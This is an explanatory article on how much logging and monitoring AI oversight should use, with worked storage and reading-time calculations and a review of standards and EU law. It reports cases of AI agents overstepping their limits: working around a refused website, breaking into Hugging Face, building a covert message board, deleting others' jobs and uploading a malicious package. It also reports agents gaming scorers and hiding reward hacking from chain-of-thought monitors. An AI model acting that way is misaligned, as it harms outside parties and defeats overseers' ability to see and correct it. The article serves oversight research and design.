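# How Much Telemetry and Logging an AI Oversight System Should Collect

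## What an oversight system records, and the quantities in dispute

AI oversight means keeping what AI systems do visible to the people responsible for them, so that those people can understand it and intervene. They rely on telemetry, which is data a running system sends out about its own activity, such as events, measurements and timings. The organisation in charge keeps some of this data as logs, which are time-stamped records of what the system did. An organisation can't investigate an event that left no record, but it also can't read most of what it keeps, so engineers, researchers and policy writers disagree about how much it should collect. Some would record broadly because nobody knows in advance which records will matter, while others would record selectively and spend the effort on the records that somebody will examine.

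The spread of AI agents has sharpened the dispute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text) running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. An agent can take hundreds of steps that nobody watches, whereas a chatbot's answer usually fits on a page and the person who asked for it reads it. Reid and colleagues write that oversight of even a single agent depends on a reviewer keeping up with the pace and volume of its decisions.

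### One session, from activity to action

Suppose an employee asks an agent to collect published figures on medical spending. A session runs from that first instruction to the end of the agent's work, and the transcript is the full record of the session, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. A tool call is a request to other software, such as fetching a web page or running a command. Midway through the session, a government website refuses the agent's request, and the agent tries another way in. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with a similar task got into the Australian Medicare website. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that "was denied access, then tried a different way again" should have counted as a red flag.

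The refusal and the second attempt are activity. Software then captures some of that activity as data. Engineers generally don't rely on the agent's own account of its run. The auditing tool in *A^2E* (2026) instead observes the points where the surrounding framework already handles model calls and tool calls. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes the common format, in which each agent invocation, model call or tool call becomes a "span", one timed step, and the spans together form a trace. *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), from the cloud software industry foundation CNCF, recommends a trace for every session as its timeline. In the medical-spending session, the refused request would be one span and the second attempt another, perhaps a few seconds later.

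The trace is then stored, and monitors scan it. A monitor is an automated system that reads records and flags some of them, and a flagged record is an alert. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this process at AI companies, where monitor models review transcripts of the companies' own agents, and human reviewers judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and choose a response. The response is the last stage, action. OpenAI described the steps it took for one limited release: it identified problems, paused access, built new evaluations from what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring.

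GovAI's account concerns offline monitoring, in which the scan happens after the agent has acted. METR, an AI safety research organisation, has described a monitor that instead checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out and pauses for human review if the action looks harmful. In that design, scanning comes before both the action and the storage of its record.

A session can drop out of the sequence at any point. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) lists among its limits that activity related to the attack was missing from the datasets METR had. Scanning was also more limited than usual, because the models ran without the auto-review systems that OpenAI uses in production, according to the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI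 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool did flag suspicious activity on June 27, that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack began on July 11. Capture, scanning and alerting had all worked on June 27, so a bigger log would have helped only if it had changed the staff's judgment.

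### What an organisation can capture, and which organisation

Two kinds of organisation can capture data, and they don't see the same things. The developer trains the model and often runs it for others, while the deployer puts the agent to work.

| Material | In the medical-spending session | Who can usually capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The employee's request and any standing instructions | Developer and deployer |
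| Outputs | The agent's messages and its finished table of figures | Developer and deployer |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts, for example about the refusal | Developer; the deployer may get only a summary |
| Tool calls | The request for the page, the refusal, the second attempt | Whoever runs the harness |
| Network traffic | Connections between the agent's machine and the government site | Whoever runs the machine or its network |
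| Activations | The numbers inside the model while it computes | Whoever runs the model |

OpenAI holds in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Outsiders who want the raw chain of thought have to ask the developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they monitor AI internally. A deployer that runs an openly published model on its own hardware can itself record everything in the table, including activations, which a small classifier called a probe can read but which take far more space than text.

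Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, sort logging methods by ten criteria, and the list makes a decent inventory of the choices an engineer faces. Three criteria concern where to log: across a whole run, at each call to a model or tool, or at the messages that pass between agents and system components. Five concern content:

- the state of the agents and how they relate to one another
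- inputs and results
- measurements such as timing, token use and cost
- reasoning
- the permissions that applied to an action

The remaining two concern how logging is done. An engineer can build it into the agent's own software, which gives direct access to agent-specific details, or intercept traffic at a boundary such as a gateway, which needs no access to the agent's internals. None of the ten includes activations. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds one item, the agent's reads from and writes to stored memory.

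What an oversight system can log also depends on who owns the agents. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can in principle log all of them. Reid and colleagues contrast that with agents from several organisations under shared rules, and with agents that meet strangers' agents on the open internet. In both cases, part of the activity happens on somebody else's machines. Arora told The Indian Express that no single company can then see the full picture, and that good tools for watching an interaction between two organisations' AI don't really exist yet.

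### Five quantities that "more logging" can mean

A proposal to log more could mean raising any of five quantities: coverage, depth, retention, the share of logs that monitors scan, and the share that people read. An organisation can maximise one and leave the others near zero.

Coverage is the share of all AI activity that leaves a record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls full-content logging expensive at scale and proposes that records hold identifiers, labels, hashes and pointers to the content. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. An investigator can use it to check that the text hasn't changed, but nobody can reliably reconstruct the text from it. Such a scheme could achieve complete coverage by recording every step of every session, but reviewers could read the content only if someone had kept it.

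That scheme lacks depth, the amount recorded about each event. A research team that saves prompts, reasoning and activations for one session in a thousand has great depth but only 0.1% coverage. Tech Policy Press' *We can't monitor AI agents at scale* treats how much detail to log and where to monitor heavily as separate decisions for a deployer. It cites network security, where engineers adopted sampling schemes such as logging one packet in every 1,000.

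Retention is how long a record is kept. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offered users only a rolling window of logs, with no searchable history. A user could log every event in full there and still lose access to the records once the window had moved on. An accounts department that keeps its monthly bills for AI use for ten years has long retention but very little depth.

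The share scanned is the portion of all activity that monitors read. A system can store much more than it scans, as OpenAI's recent trouble shows. After finding that its agents had entered government websites, the company began going back through old records "month by month", in its words as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. The Medicare intrusion dates from June 18, and The Indian Express dates the start of OpenAI's disclosures about government sites to September 23. OpenAI had kept the records but still had to search them for this kind of activity. By contrast, a monitor that checks every action as it happens but saves only its alerts scans 100% of activity and leaves almost nothing for an investigator who later wants to know about something the monitor missed.

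The last quantity is the share read, the portion that human reviewers look at. Some harnesses hold an action at a checkpoint until a person approves it. If every action must pass a checkpoint, people read something about every action, though maybe only one line. This doesn't require a monitor, and the harness may keep no record afterwards.

The word "coverage" can easily mislead because it can refer to any of three of these quantities. A company that claims to cover all its sessions may mean that it records them all or that monitors scan them all. It very rarely means that people read them all, because even a fairly modest operation produces too many sessions for that.

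### An invented company with fixed numbers

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. Its agents run 100,000 sessions a day, each 50,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text). Each day, 10 sessions contain something that needs action, such as an agent working around a refusal or copying a password where it shouldn't. That is a base rate of 0.01%. The company has 20 reviewers who each work 8 hours a day, for a total of 160 hours of human attention.

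The invented company's 100,000 daily sessions, at 50,000 tokens each, produce 5 billion tokens a day. At roughly four bytes per token, the usual rule of thumb for English, that is 20 gigabytes of text a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Plain text is cheap to store, but the cost rises if the company also stores activations or logs the same prompt again every time the harness resends it to the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes* describes an internal data store 30 million times the size of the invented company's daily text.

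Reading is another matter. By the same sort of rule a token is about three quarters of a word, so a session runs to 37,500 words. At 250 words a minute a reviewer needs 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours, to get through one. The whole team's 160 hours therefore buy 64 sessions a day out of 100,000:

64 ÷ 100,000 = 0.064%

To read everything, the company would need 250,000 hours a day, or 31,250 reviewers rather than the 20 it has. The assumed speed of 250 words a minute is for ordinary prose, and transcripts are full of code, error messages and machine output, which take longer to follow. A reviewer who skims will get through more than 64 transcripts but miss more in each. The figure also leaves no time for discussing hard cases, or for the false alarms and queues that come with a working alert system.

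Real volumes can be much larger. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI is analysing 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The invented company would need about 6,800 years to produce that much text. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI заявляет, что расследование взломов обходится ей в $500 000 долларов ежедневно* (2026), put the reading time at roughly 66 million years for one person reading 240 words a minute without sleep. That figure implies six bytes a word, which treats all 50 petabytes as English prose. Much of the data is surely something else, and the amount of readable text may be far smaller, but no plausible correction would make it small enough for a human staff to read. OpenAI is using AI to sift the data. METR's investigators had far less material in the Hugging Face case, just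 over a thousand extremely long transcripts, but they still had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

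## What a record must contain to be useful

The invented company's team can read 64 transcripts a day, but a reviewer may read all 37,500 words of one without finding the fact she needs. Suppose the log shows that an agent sent a file to an outside address at 14:02 and had permission to send files. If the log doesn't record what sort of data the file held, she can't tell whether patient records left the company, no matter how many more timestamps she has. The same log would be adequate for someone who only wanted to know how many files the agents sent that day.

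*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) defines a record as adequate for a yes-or-no finding about particular events if some procedure, applied to the record alone, would reliably recover the right answer. Janssen argues that the record needs both a typing, which assigns an event to the category that matters (this file is health data, that address is outside the company), and a relation between events, such as a message drawing on a certain document or a permission still being valid when the agent used it. Janssen does not claim that these are enough, because a well-designed record can still be incomplete or false.

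### Fields for four different uses

People use records of AI activity to detect problems, reconstruct events, assign responsibility, and study how agents behave in general. These uses need different fields. In the second row, a "sub-agent" is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task.

| Field | Detecting a problem | Reconstructing events | Assigning responsibility | Studying behaviour |
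|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Needed to spot an agent exceeding its authority | Needed to tell agents apart | Needed, with who granted each permission and when it lapsed | Model version and settings matter most |
| Links between agents and sub-agents | Needed when several agents each do part of the harm | Needed | Needed to trace an instruction to its origin | Needed for research on groups of agents |
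| Tool inputs and results | Needed | Needed | Needed to show what the agent had seen when it acted | Needed |
| Reasoning | Often helps | Helps to explain a choice | Helps, but is weak evidence alone | Very useful |
| Network records | Can reveal connections missing from tool logs | Useful as an independent check | Helps to show which machine made contact | Useful for some questions |

A monitor can detect the problem in the medical-spending session only if it sees the refusal and the changed second request. If the log holds only tool names, the agent appears to have fetched two pages, as it was supposed to. A record that lets a monitor detect a problem may still not support an investigation. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated monitors, tests whether they can detect misbehaviour, but not whether they can locate it in a long transcript or identify its cause.

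To reconstruct an incident, investigators need a record of routine steps as well as errors. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against logging only errors and exceptions, because investigators then can't piece together the full sequence. In the medical-spending session, an error-only log would include the website's refusal but omit the agent's later break-in, which would count as a success. Network records can supply details missing from the log of a tool call. The harness may log that the agent ran a script, but only the network record shows which machines the script contacted.

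Responsibility often depends on how the actions of different agents and people are connected. Janssen describes two agents in one organisation, one with access to confidential deal documents and one with authority to message a trading desk. The organisation allows both actions. A violation occurred only if information from the documents reached the message, which a list of permitted actions can't show. An investigator may also want to know whether a person could have stopped the agent. For that, the record must show who had the authority to intervene at that moment and how much time they had. Engineers who design logs around the agent's own actions can easily leave this out.

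Anyone who studies behaviour needs to compare many sessions, including ordinary ones. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times on synthetic documents. Monitors that looked within single runs mostly found the same low-severity defects. Monitors that compared runs found far fewer problems, but 24% of these were in the second most serious of four classes. Comparing runs would have been much harder if their records had lacked a common format and identifiers. Even with these records, the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because the system's own defects masked the errors.

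### Actions alone, or actions and reasoning

OpenAI found that monitors do far better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without this reasoning on transcripts in which agents had a side task. The reasoning improved detection when an agent wrote openly about the side task but its tool calls contained no sign of it. The researchers still kept action-only monitoring as their main setting, because an overseer may not have access to the reasoning, and the reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent.

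Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested open models that pass each token through the same layers several times. They planted information in the prompt and scored how well a monitor could tell that the model had relied on it. On three of the eight tasks, extra passes through the layers barely changed the scores of monitors that read the reasoning, but scores based on actions dropped significantly. The models were small (1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters), so the size of the effect may not carry over to deployed systems. But the result fits the general pattern that an answer or a tool call often gives little indication of why the model produced it.

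Reasoning can also give a monitor earlier warning. Before the agent makes the second request in the medical-spending session, it might write that it will look for another way in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

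The usefulness of logged reasoning depends on the quality of that reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests of whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The paper calls the second property "coverage", which is different from the share of activity an organisation records. Several leading models of 2025 did well on both tests, though the researchers measured default behaviour, not deliberate evasion.

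A more capable monitor evidently can't make up for information that a model never wrote down. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with rewards that departed from the stated task. Some then wrote reasoning that appeared to comply, or wrote hardly any, and exploited the reward in their output. The best monitoring score was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised two versions of the score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The monitor did catch the exploit when the reasoning stayed long and included a draft of the answer.

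An organisation should judge its records by what a monitor catches with them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes this argument about detection rates, noting that a model can score well on every measure of reasoning quality and still evade its monitors. Reasoning text takes little storage and is usually worth keeping, but it is a poor substitute for tool inputs and results, especially as OpenAI expects that the monitorability of reasoning may break down in future.

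### Whether more logs help without types and links

Janssen predicts that if an organisation logs more without adding types and relations, the extra logs will bring diminishing oversight value for the questions it still can't answer. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would get a plain action log with events, times and permission decisions. The second would also get a graph of which events derived from which, and the third would get the log, the graph and the legal types. If the first panel answered questions about relations as well as the third, the theory would fail or prove trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had not recruited the panels, so the prediction was still untested.

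In its narrowest form, the prediction is true almost by definition, because if a log lacks the answer to a question, more entries of the same kind will lack it too. Its importance depends on how closely real logs resemble Janssen's plain one, which has no content. A full transcript might include the text of the file that left at 14:02, and a capable monitor could recognise patient records without a label. Janssen accepts that a record may carry the type or relation in any equivalent form, and that the theory may be trivial if the records organisations already keep contain both.

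Other researchers have tested parts of the claim. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, examines violations that show up only in a comparison between two runs. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that her delivery address is 12 Mill Road. If that is another customer's address, the assistant has leaked private data, but the reply looks just like a correct one. Xu measures monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean replies they approve, and proves a limit for any monitor that sees a single transcript:

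balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the statistical patterns of leaking and clean transcripts differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At 0, no monitor can do better than chance at telling them apart. Extra text raises the limit on a monitor's performance only if it makes leaking transcripts look more different from clean ones.

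Xu then varied what the monitors received. When they had a comparison rule and an instruction to imagine a second run, they averaged 50.4%, which is chance. With the customer's true stored address but no rule for using it, they averaged 68.2%. With both the stored address and the rule, all six models tested scored 100%. A real second run, plus the rule, gave 90.0%. No amount of extra transcript would have had the same effect as one piece of reference data and an instruction to compare it. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind today's best. Newer models might work out the comparison for themselves, but they would still need the stored address.

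Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, kept the underlying material fixed and changed its arrangement. Their software extracts pieces of evidence from an agent's transcript or code, groups them into behaviours (for example, a demand, the agent's action and its response), and links related behaviours. Each piece keeps a pointer to its source. The researchers gave eight models either this linked version or the original material, and asked them to find decisions that a user ought to check. In most settings, the models chose decisions and located evidence better with the linked version, though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse on two of three measures in one part of the benchmark. All the tests concerned software engineering.

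Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), which Xu cites, offers the closest comparison between the volume of a record and its structure. The study tested monitors on attacks spread over a series of code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links from one change to the next did substantially better than monitors that only saw more of the history. As part of a group of monitors, it cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

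These results support Janssen on questions about how events relate, though none of them measures a curve of diminishing returns. They also give some support for keeping raw records. Sun and colleagues' software built its links afterwards, without any calls to a language model, so an engineer doesn't have to foresee every link when designing the log. Xu's results show the risk of looking only where a problem is expected. Monitors that compared only the requested field between runs caught 99.7% of the leaks in that field but 1.4% of those elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. A sensible design would therefore have typed fields for the questions an organisation expects and raw content for the ones it doesn't. Some facts still have to be recorded at the time, such as who had authority to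 stop an agent at 14:02, because software can't work them out later if the transcript contains no trace of them.

### Two storage calculations

Logs can grow many times larger without containing any more information. A language model has no memory between calls, so the harness normally resends the whole conversation each time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for telemetry, defines the input field of a model call as the chat history that the model received. If an engineer turns that field on, the early messages will be stored again with every call.

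Suppose one of the invented company's sessions consists of 100 model calls, each of which adds 500 tokens. The session contains 100 × 500 = 50,000 distinct tokens. The prompt is 500 tokens long at the first call, 1,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last, so a log of every full prompt holds:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 500 × 5,050 = 2,525,000 tokens

That is about 50 times the distinct text. Across 100,000 sessions, the company would store roughly 1 terabyte a day instead of 20 gigabytes. A monitor that read every logged prompt in full would also process 50 times as many tokens without gaining any information.

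The company can avoid this by storing only the additions. Each entry then holds its 500 new tokens and a pointer to the entry before it. To see what the model received at call 40, an investigator joins the first 40 additions, which come to 20,000 tokens. The engineer can also store a hash of the full prompt at each call so the investigator can check the rebuilt prompt. Hashes are commonly 32 bytes, so the 100 hashes add 3.2 kilobytes to a session of about 200 kilobytes.

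When a conversation grows too long, some harnesses replace older messages with a summary or drop them. The log has to record each such change as a separate event. Otherwise, an investigator will rebuild a prompt that the model never saw, and may conclude that the agent ignored an instruction that the harness had deleted.

Activations are expensive for a different reason, because they really are new data. In a model whose layers each produce 4,096 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number, one layer yields 8,192 bytes for a token whose text takes about 4. For the invented company's daily 5 billion tokens, that comes to:

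5,000,000,000 × 8,192 bytes ≈ 41 terabytes a day

This is about 2,000 times the daily text, and a year of it would fill 15 petabytes. If the model had 32 layers and the company kept data from all of them, that would come to 1.3 petabytes every day.

An organisation can instead read the activations as the model produces them and save only the result. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) does the first part, monitoring a model's last four layers during generation for signs that the model is gaming its evaluation. If the invented company kept one 2-byte score per token, it would need 10 gigabytes a day, half as much as for the text. However, it couldn't later apply a new probe to activations it hadn't saved. If it has kept the exact text and still has the same model, it can, in principle, run the text through the model again and recover close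 approximations. Recording the model version, which takes very little space, can therefore avoid the need to store petabytes of activations, as long as the developer doesn't retire that version.

### What standards and the law require

OpenTelemetry sets a low minimum. Its conventions require the type of operation and the provider for every model call, along with an error type if the call failed and a conversation identifier where one is available. They recommend details such as token counts and the name of the model that responded. Prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results are optional. Under the conventions, developers should not capture instructions, messages and outputs by default, since these are sensitive and often large. A default record of the medical-spending session would probably include the two tool calls and perhaps an error code for the refusal. It wouldn't show which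 page the agent requested or how its second attempt differed from the first.

For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, the same conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere and putting references to it in the trace. An organisation can then give engineers access to timings and costs while letting far fewer people open the messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to operations such as creating an agent. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that they were still in development, with no official release, on August 21.

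MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends logging much more content. Its entry on AI telemetry logging advises organisations to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it adds the intermediate steps of actions and decisions, data access and tool use, installation commands, and the agent's identity. This advice is voluntary. AWS suggests seven standard fields: timestamp, trace identifier, agent identifier, session identifier, type of operation, reason for the decision, and outcome. It has no separate field for the permission that applied, though an investigator would need that information to decide whether the agent had exceeded its authority. AWS also advises removing personal information before logs reach storage. For example, software can replace a patient's name with the label "patient name", so that the log still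 shows what type of data was removed.

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI tools for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring. The article specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

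Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly privacy law, can change the period in both cases. Six months of the invented company's complete text would take about 3.7 terabytes, so storage is hardly an obstacle. A deployer that follows ordinary engineering practice could still delete logs too early. AWS suggests keeping operational logs for only 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years.

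These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

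A log that meets Article 12 may still be inadequate for the people who have to use it. Article 14 requires that humans be able to oversee a high-risk system, which includes understanding it, intervening in it and overriding it. Janssen argues that a plain event log could satisfy part of the recording duty yet provide no evidence that such oversight was possible, because an investigator couldn't tell from it whether anyone had been in a position to intervene. In an appendix, Janssen rates this reading of the law as defensible but contestable.

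## The case for recording everything

The case for recording everything is that an organisation that records selectively has to guess which facts investigators will want, and is likely to guess wrong. "Everything" here means the full text of every session in training, testing and ordinary use, kept for months whether or not anyone plans to read it. It usually excludes activations because of their size.

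The argument has four premises:

- Nobody can list the important failures in advance.
- Nobody can recover what the organisation didn't record.
- Some harms show up only when someone compares many sessions.
- Storing text costs very little next to missing an incident.

Each faces a serious objection. The incidents of 2026 are a good test, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published a fair amount about what they recorded, what their monitors scanned and what their staff noticed.

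### The Hugging Face incident, from May to July 2026

OpenAI usually keeps its agents isolated from one another during training and testing. On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file that its task required, so it left a note in a shared store of software packages asking for the file. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26, some agents also had internet access that OpenAI hadn't meant to give them.

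Around that time, according to OpenAI, one of its internal teams noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access, but this didn't lead to effective escalation. A month later, the on-call staff who investigated the June 27 alert also learned of the board and let the evaluation continue. Late on July 4, the agents' activity overwhelmed the package store. Responders then found an administrator-level compromise, took the store offline and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for this response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board by July 8.

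The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and the company disclosed a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected its own data. On July 19, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they could connect the parts quickly because both had kept their records.

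Between July 8 and July 13, the main gap was that no monitor scanned the agents' transcripts, which recorded their reasoning, much of it very frank. OpenAI already ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its major training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that produced the attack. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

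In late May and on June 27, by contrast, people saw some of what was happening and didn't stop it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. SiliconANGLE describes another case, in which OpenAI's models were active on a wiki and the company treated their behaviour as a research matter rather than a security one. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a developer intended) "largely as a research question".

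Since the incident, OpenAI has been isolating its research systems more strictly and training its models to stay within their tasks. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the machines that run its research, so it will record more. But little in its account suggests that a lack of records allowed the attack to proceed. The records were most useful afterwards, when OpenAI and outside investigators tried to work out what had happened.

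### Failures that nobody listed in advance

An engineer deciding in April 2026 which events to log would probably have included attempts to reach the internet and the use of stolen passwords. The engineer is very unlikely to have thought of agents leaving each other messages in folder names, which is how OpenAI's agents communicated on the board they built on July 8.

OpenAI later searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past runs, using monitors it had improved to catch more of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It found that complex cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly flat, but serious forms of it, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. The first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the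 package store was on April 20, more than a month before the internal team noticed anything. Few of these runs would have seemed worth saving when they happened.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simple text search for the board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. Nobody could have written that search in June, because the agents hadn't yet started using those letters. OpenAI could run it in August because it had kept transcripts without knowing which ones would matter.

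The investigators revised their report considerably because of the additional material. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a large project, but discovered on their last visit that it was part of an agent's name. That agent's successor, which took a similar name, had coordinated much of the work on the board.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test within hours of setting up the board. They seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A log of actions alone would have looked much the same if the agents had wanted to steal the answers, which is the obvious guess.

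Engineers may reply that they don't have to predict failures as long as they define boundaries. If an agent isn't allowed on the internet, any outside connection is a warning, however the agent made it. The list of boundaries is fairly short, and ordinary security tools can monitor them. The alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from such tools and didn't depend on anyone reading a transcript. Arora also argues in The Indian Express that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against.

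This reply is strong when the aim is to detect break-ins, but weaker when agents misuse access they legitimately have. The agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no vulnerability, so there was no intrusion for a monitoring tool to detect. An alarm at a boundary also doesn't show why an agent crossed it. The premise is therefore a good reason to keep full transcripts for investigators, but it doesn't show that an organisation needs them to notice most intrusions.

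### Records that nobody made

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, describes an incident in which an agent working for an employee deleted other computing jobs. Anthropic had not logged this employee's use of AI, and its automated offline monitoring didn't cover that use either, so it could not confirm what the agent had intended. The agent might have mistaken the jobs for its own, thought they were abandoned, or known that other people needed them. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, but Anthropic had no record of the reasoning that might have shown which was true. A transcript as long as one of the invented company's sessions would have taken up about 200 kilobytes.

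Anthropic was much better placed to study an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because it had the transcript. During a cybersecurity test, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. To test how much that belief mattered, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, then reran the model. The model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A rerun can't prove what drove the original behaviour, but this one makes an innocent mistake a less convincing explanation. Anthropic has also published the transcript, so other researchers can try their own changes.

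The company's cyber incidents also show how long a record can go unexamined. They all took place in a part of Anthropic's operations that it sampled at 0.2%. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of the tests to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30. Full transcripts don't shorten that delay if almost no person or machine is reading them.

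It isn't clear whether anyone saw a warning sign in the meantime. US congressman Greg Casar has asked Anthropic whether its staff, or those of Irregular, an outside testing company, noticed anything unusual in the test environments before July 23, including unexpected outgoing network traffic. He also asked about the environments' network logs. Casar had first raised the matter on August 10 and wrote that Anthropic's response did not address it. If nobody noticed anything, the obvious remedy is more scanning, but if somebody did, Anthropic has the same escalation problem that OpenAI had in May.

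Another case from the Risk Report involves the classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could check them afterwards. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, all eleven months would come to about 1 terabyte of text.

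A late check of this kind is valuable because the company can learn whether anyone obtained dangerous help and who they were, but it can't take back an answer that somebody read eleven months earlier. Stored transcripts are therefore a poor replacement for a classifier that blocks an answer before anyone sees it, but they help the company find out what the classifier missed.

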